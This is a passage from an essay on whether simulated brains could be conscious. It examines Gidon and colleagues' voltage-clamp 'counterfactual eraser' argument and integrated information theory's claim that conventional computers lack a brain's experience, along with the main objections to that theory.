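Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with the heart. Replaying the activity of every heart muscle cell would pump blood, even if the cells no longer influenced each other. If replaying the activity of every neuron would not produce experience, then consciousness, unlike pumping, depends on cells influencing each other. Oddly, this would mean that a visual implant might improve a blind person's vision by stimulating more neurons, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the implant would control so much of the cortex that experience would begin to disappear.

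### Five neurons and a green light

The first replay has an obvious effect: it stops neurons from influencing each other. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum describe a replay that has no obvious effect. They simulated a "brain" with two input nodes representing the visual thalamus and five cortical neurons, each receiving input from three others. Each neuron is a single compartment without dendrites. Green light activates both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only one node, and one neuron fires.

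Gidon and his colleagues recorded the voltage of each neuron during green light and replayed it through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron at a chosen voltage. In its simplest form, the clamp injects the current

$$I_{clamp}=\frac{V_{command}-V}{R}$$

where $V$ is the neuron's actual voltage, $V_{command}$ is the recorded one and $R$ is the electrode's resistance. With a resistance of 1 megaohm, a difference of 1 millivolt produces a current of 1 nanoampere. If there is no difference, there is no current.

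| Light | Replay of green recording | What the clamp injects | Neurons that fire | Could another light change the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | Nothing | All five | Yes |
| Red | Off | Nothing | One | Yes |
| None | On | Current to replace both inputs | All five | No |
| Red | On | Current to replace the missing input | All five | No |
| Green | On | Nothing | All five | No |

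In both the first and last rows, the neurons have the same voltages and affect each other in the same way, and the clamp injects no current. The puzzle is that in the last row, the network can no longer respond differently to red. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only the responses that would have occurred to other lights.

Nobody has to believe that five neurons see green. Gidon and his colleagues invite readers to substitute any computation they think sufficient for experience. The argument then has six steps:

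1. Experiencing green consists in performing a certain computation.
2. Which computation a network performs depends partly on how it would respond to other inputs.
3. With the clamp on, the network would respond to every light as it does to green, so it no longer performs that computation.
4. Switching on the clamp therefore changes or ends the experience.
5. But when the light is green, the clamp changes no voltage and no interaction between neurons.
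6. Something that makes no such change cannot alter experience.

Steps 4 to 6 contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. Gidon and his colleagues reject the first.

### Which premise should go?

Step 1 is stronger than Chalmers's principle. He says that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, which leaves open whether systems with different organisations can share an experience. A functionalist could say that the free and clamped networks perform different computations that both produce an experience of green. But the clamped network goes through one fixed sequence of states whatever the input. If a fixed sequence is enough for experience, it is hard to explain why Searle's wall is not conscious.

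Step 5 is exactly true only in a program. The input nodes fire at random, so the clamp stays idle only if the same random spikes occur again. A living brain never repeats its noise, so the clamp would constantly have to cancel the new noise and reproduce the earlier noise. But the argument is about a view that applies to programs as well as brains, so one program where step 5 is exactly true is enough.

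Step 3 depends on whether the clamp is part of the system. Gidon and his colleagues say that it is, in the sense that matters to a functionalist, because presenting a red light shows that the rules for moving between states have changed. A functionalist can use this answer against step 5. If the clamp is part of the system, it adds a component that monitors every neuron and is ready to intervene, so it is misleading to say that nothing has changed. If the clamp is outside the system, the network may still have its old organisation, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile even though it would not break if dropped. Testing the network with the clamp attached does not show what the network would do alone.

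Other functionalists would reject step 6 because a thing's dispositions, meaning what it would do in other circumstances, can be real features of it. John Locke imagined a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The lock doesn't change what he does, but because of it he is not free to leave. Experience may not resemble freedom in this respect, since it seems more like an event than an ability. Many people will find it hard to believe that a device could remove their present pain by being set to do something it never does.

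The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this intuition in 1989. He imagined a machine that could only go through one fixed series of states, then imagined connecting spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. The spare parts gave the machine the responses to other inputs that a computation requires, but did nothing during the actual run. If experience depends on computation, adding idle parts could therefore make a machine conscious. Gidon and his colleagues instead start with a working network and remove its ability to respond differently. One reply to Maudlin is that his machine goes through its states for the wrong reasons. That reply doesn't apply to their version, because the neurons in the clamped network still cause each other to fire.

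A functionalist who finds both results unacceptable can reject step 2 and say that only the causal processes that actually occur matter. On this view, the network has the same experience with or without the idle clamp. The 2022 replay differs because its neurons do not cause each other to fire. This is the most natural response, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a conscious simulation. The processes that actually occur in a computer are changes in its memory and processors, which resemble brain activity much less than the computer's computation resembles the brain's.

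Gidon and his colleagues suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", the responses that a brain's physical make-up allows, instead of computational ones. This proposal has a similar problem, because a clamp on a living brain would block many of those responses too, and could do so while injecting almost no current. If the blocked responses matter to experience, a nearly idle device can change it, as in the original puzzle. If they don't, it is unclear why other unrealised responses should matter.

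Dendritic integration theory may also be vulnerable, because apical–somatic coupling depends partly on what the dendrite could do. A clamp on the cell body removes the dendrite's ability to change the cell's firing, even when the clamp is idle. The theory's defenders would have to say whether consciousness requires that ability or only the influence the dendrite actually has.

If Gidon and colleagues' argument succeeds, it shows that computation alone does not explain experience. A machine could still be conscious because of some other physical property, so the argument does not establish their conclusion that the greater risk is treating unconscious machines as conscious.

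## What does integrated information theory say about a simulated cortex?

Gidon, Aru and Larkum leave open which physical property might produce experience. In integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, that property is the power of a system's parts to affect each other as a single whole. The theory implies that an ordinary computer would lack a brain's experience even if it simulated every neuron perfectly, although hardware wired like a brain might have it. This conclusion follows fairly well from the theory, but it depends on the part that experiments have tested least.

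### From experience to cause and effect

Most theories start with the brain and ask which activity accompanies experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start with experience. They list five properties that they think every experience has, and turn each into a requirement for the physical system behind it:

- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for whoever has it, so only the system's effects on itself count.
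- Information: an experience is specific, so the system's present state must single out a particular past state and future state.
- Integration: an experience is one whole, so cutting the system into parts must reduce its power over itself.
- Exclusion: an experience has definite limits, so one particular set of units counts, and sets that overlap with it do not.
- Composition: an experience has structure, so subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own.

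To measure this "cause–effect power", a researcher would put the units into every possible state and record what happens next. Suppose that A and B are two units that can be on or off, and that each copies the other at every step. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be the reverse. If the researcher cuts the connection from A to B and B receives noise instead, that next state has a probability of only one half. In simplified form, the loss is

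$$\varphi = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state in the intact system and $q$ is its probability after the cut. Here $\varphi$ is $1\times\log_2(1/0.5)$, or 1 "ibit", the theory's own unit. The full calculation also looks backwards in time. It compares different ways of dividing the system and uses the one that does the least damage, relative to the damage possible. If B copies A but A ignores B, a cut in the direction from B to A loses nothing, so $\varphi$ is zero. A network whose signals only travel forwards is therefore never a whole, however large it is.

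The theory calls a set of units a complex if it has a higher $\varphi$ than any set that overlaps with it. This rule applies to cases like Whyte and colleagues' ring, which could have been one conscious system or ten. A ring built from physical cells would be one system if the whole ring had the highest $\varphi$, and several if smaller groups within it had a higher $\varphi$ than the whole.

The theory identifies an experience with the full pattern of causes and effects within a complex. According to the theory, the total for that pattern, written Φ, measures how much consciousness there is. Φ depends heavily on how the units are wired together. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show two six-unit networks, one with a Φ of 0.48 ibits and the other with a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

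### Why the program does not count

When a simulated thalamic cell excites a simulated cortical cell, a processor reads numbers from memory, does a calculation and stores the result. The theory applies to the physical parts that do this, because they are what a researcher could manipulate and observe. The simulated cells are a way of describing what those parts do.

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch applied this to detailed brain simulations in *Consciousness* (2014), where they cite Markram's work. They write that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated star would not bend space-time around the computer. This comparison has the same weakness as Searle's rainstorm, because it assumes that consciousness is something a simulation cannot reproduce. But they also consider whether the computer itself, as a physical system, would be conscious. They suspect that it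 would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component of a digital circuit is connected to only a few others.

### A four-unit system and the computer that copies it

Ten years later, in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall, Koch, Tononi and colleagues checked this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains how the example works.

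The target is a network of four on–off units, P, Q, R and S. It has 16 possible states, and a fixed rule determines which state follows which. The computer that simulates it has 117 units:

1. Four data registers hold the present state of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers store the target's rule as a table.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, combines the present state with the table to find the next state.
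4. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but the two then go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | Yes | No ($\varphi$ is 0) |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | 391.25 ibits | At most 6 ibits |

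Marshall and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different four-unit network. The new network had a very different pattern of causes and effects, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple. The researchers attribute this to bottlenecks, central components through which most of the computer's signals must pass. A larger computer of the same design could simulate a far more complicated system, but it would still have bottlenecks.

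Chandaria and colleagues point out that the example is limited because the computer produces the same outputs as the target by a different method. It looks up the answer in a table, whereas P, Q, R and S act on each other directly. Chalmers's principle covers only systems whose parts are organised in the same way, so he could agree that this computer lacks whatever experience the target has. The example therefore counts against the view that identical behaviour guarantees identical experience, but it does not directly test a program that simulates each neuron and synapse separately.

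Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without having our experience. The bottlenecks are a good reason to expect the same result when the neurons are simulated, since a more detailed program would still run on the same kind of processor.

### A simulated cortex and thalamus

On this theory, the calcium spikes, thalamic gating and closed loops that distinguish one simulation from another are features of the program. Giving the cells of the mouse cortex on Fugaku active dendrites would change the numbers in the computer's memory but not the computer's wiring. The theory implies much the same about Whyte and colleagues' ring and a simulation of a whole human brain if they run on the same machine. Each tiny complex would have a trace of experience, but none of these traces would resemble the experience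 of the simulated animal.

The theory's conclusion could be different if the network were built out of physical parts. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Marshall and colleagues want to analyse neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems. They suggest programming one to behave like a target network, then checking whether its causal structure matches too. A neuromorphic chip would not necessarily match, because some use one circuit to simulate many neurons in turn.

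According to the theory, the outcome of the thought experiment in which chips replace neurons therefore depends on how the replacement is done. The brain's causal structure could survive if each chip has its own connections and counts as a single unit, but not if one central computer takes over the work of all the neurons. Consciousness could also be lost suddenly, because replacing one more neuron might give a different set of units the highest $\varphi$. Chalmers considered such a sudden loss implausible.

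### Koch's verdict

Koch states the conclusion more firmly than Findlay and colleagues, who qualify it with "possibly". An interviewer for Communications of the ACM asked him whether a supercomputer that simulated the brain in full biological detail would be conscious. He said no, and that it made no difference whether the machine was simulating a brain, simulating the weather or playing poker. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Koch, then president and chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, made the same claim about "digital brains" in a public lecture.

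Koch was a leader of the institute that built some of the most detailed simulations of cortex, but he thought no such program could have a brain's experience. He could consistently hold this view because a simulation can be useful for research without being conscious. His colleague Anton Arkhipov, in his own cautions, listed missing parts that a later model could include, whereas Koch's objection would apply even to a model with nothing missing.

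According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. The figures for the computer above come from an idealised model with 117 units. Koch therefore overstated what researchers have done when he told the interviewer that one can compute the causal power of conventional chips and find that it is minute.

### Choosing the units and calculating Φ

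Φ depends on how one divides a system into units, how long a time step one uses and which states one distinguishes. A computer's units could be transistors, logic gates or whole processors. The theory's rule is to use whichever description gives the highest $\varphi$. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody has investigated how to search through the possible descriptions.

Marshall and colleagues report that the 117-unit computer still does not match its target when they group its components into larger units. A supercomputer such as Fugaku is a harder case because its nodes work in parallel, so one could treat each node as a unit and ask whether the nodes together form a complex. The theory's defenders can reply that every larger unit must itself be integrated, and that a node, being an ordinary computer, probably is not. The verdict on supercomputers therefore depends on this requirement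 as well as on the 117-unit example.

Calculating Φ quickly becomes impossible as a system grows. A system of 117 units has $2^{117}$ subsets, or about $1.7\times10^{35}$, and any of them might be a complex. Marshall and colleagues say that bottlenecks allow shortcuts for the machines that the theory considers least conscious, while neuromorphic hardware, which has no such bottlenecks, requires the full calculation.

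For a brain the problem is more basic, because Φ is not yet well defined. The formulas assume that a system's present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. This assumption fails if a researcher describes a brain by which neurons are firing now, because the next state also depends on which synapses earlier activity has weakened. Barrett and colleagues show that if the assumption fails for even one way of describing the system, the formulas give no unique answer. The formulas also can't handle quantities that vary continuously, such as a neuron's voltage.

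Defenders of the theory can answer that showing a system is not integrated is easier than measuring how integrated it is, because it only requires finding one cut that makes no difference to the system. This reasonably supports the claim that a computer is not one large complex. But the contrast between a brain and its simulation also depends on the brain having a high Φ, which nobody has established.

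Researchers use simpler measures in place of Φ. Barrett and colleagues call these proxies rather than approximations, because nobody can say how far they are from Φ. In model systems, the same change often raised some proxies and lowered others. Marshall and colleagues agree that such measures cannot reliably test the theory. Munn and colleagues calculated one for the simulated neurons in their thalamocortical model, so even a high value would reveal nothing about the computer running the model.

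### The unfolding argument

The four-unit network and the computer behave identically but differ greatly in Φ. Tononi's group presents this as a result about machines, but in 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used similar pairs to argue against integrated information theory.

Their argument starts from the fact that a feedforward network can reproduce anything a network with loops does in a limited time. If $x_t$ is the state of the looped network at step $t$, $i_t$ is its input and $f$ is its rule, its state after three steps is

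$$x_3=f\big(f(f(x_0,i_0),i_1),i_2\big)$$

The looped network applies the rule three times with the same units, while the "unfolded" network has three copies of those units in a row and uses each copy once. Unfolding 30 seconds of activity in one-millisecond steps would require 30,000 copies. The unfolded network gives the same response to every input as the looped one, but its Φ is zero because no signal returns to an earlier unit.

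Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, and the two networks would produce the same reports and behavior. Either those reports are reliable evidence and the theory is wrong about the unfolded network, or they are unreliable and no experiment can test the theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) also concludes that brain activity that accompanies consciousness cannot validate a theory of this kind.

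Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun soon published a reply defending the theory, and Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig later argued that appealing to first-person experience could not rescue it. Marshall and colleagues' approach is to test the theory in healthy adults, who know that they are conscious, and then extend it to doubtful cases. No healthy adult has an unfolded brain, so these tests cannot compare a brain with its unfolded equivalent.

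This reply is reasonable up to a point, since scientists often extend a tested theory to cases they cannot test. But experiments on people support the theory's conclusion about computers only if they favour it over rivals that make the same predictions about people. The critics' argument, though, works equally well against dendritic integration theory, or any other theory on which experience depends on how a brain produces its behaviour. Someone who accepts the argument in full has to say that a giant lookup table with the right responses would be as conscious as a person.

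### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the theory attributes far too much consciousness to some simple machines. *Giulio Tononi and Me* describes his example, a circuit that corrects errors in data. According to the theory, a large enough version would be vastly more conscious than a human being. Even a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, has a Φ that rises without limit as the grid grows, including when every gate is off. Inactive units count because Φ depends on what units could do as well as what they are doing. The replay argument also depends on this point.

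Tononi accepted this consequence in a reply titled *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. The title reflects his view that a grid of this kind would experience something like empty space. Barrett and colleagues offer a milder defence. They argue that an inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would be only an unchanging, empty expanse. They suggest describing consciousness by several measures, such as how much its contents vary, instead of by Φ alone.

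That makes the grid example less absurd, but it requires giving up the claim that Φ measures the amount of consciousness. The theory would still imply that a large grid of idle gates has more consciousness, by the theory's own measure, than a supercomputer running a perfect simulation of a human brain. Many people would take that as evidence against the theory's conclusion about the supercomputer.

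### The dispute over testability

In September 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Critics made the case at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, and Tononi and others published replies. One complaint was that the theory implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues accept that it implies a form of this view but answer that every account of how matter relates to experience has some implausible consequence.

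The word "pseudoscience" is too strong, because integrated information theory has led to testable predictions, at least one of which has failed. Supporters of rival theories agreed in advance on the design of a large experiment, and researchers did not find the lasting synchrony in the back of the cortex that supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. The theory also inspired the perturbational complexity index.

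Barrett and colleagues distinguish "weak" and "strong" versions of the theory. The weak version is that measures of integration and variety help explain when people are conscious. The strong version is that experience is identical to a cause–effect structure in any physical system. The success of the index supports the weak version, and arguably some rival theories too. But the weak version has no implications for computers, so the theory's conclusion about a simulated cortex depends entirely on the strong version, which neither the index nor any other experiment has confirmed.

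### Causation at the level of software

Other theories also tie consciousness to causal structure, but to a kind that software can provide. According to recurrent processing theory, for example, experience arises when higher areas of the cortex send signals back to lower ones. Chandaria and colleagues classify it as a computational theory, so a loop between simulated areas could count even if the processor has no matching loop of wires.

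Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set a stricter condition. They argue that a simulation must match the original's inputs and outputs and also respond as the original would to interference with its internal parts. Matching inputs and outputs alone, they say, would treat a lookup table and a network with loops as the same. They also require that the states being compared actually affect how the machine behaves, which excludes labels invented by an observer.

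In the four-unit example, switching P on in the target has the same later effects as switching on the register that represents P in the computer. But the computer has no connection that matches the one from P to Q, so reproducing the effect of cutting that connection would require rewriting part of the table. A neuron-by-neuron simulation comes closer to meeting this condition. It usually stores the strength of each synapse as a separate number, and setting that number to zero has the same effect on the simulated network as cutting the real synapse would have on the brain.

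Kanai and Ma's conclusion holds only if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, and they do not claim that any present computer qualifies. They argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which relevant structure it lacks. Tononi and his colleagues answer that the simulated neurons never act on each other directly, because every effect passes through the processor. Kanai and Ma can reply that an indirect cause is still a cause, because changing one stored number reliably changes another, which is how scientists ordinarily recognise causes.
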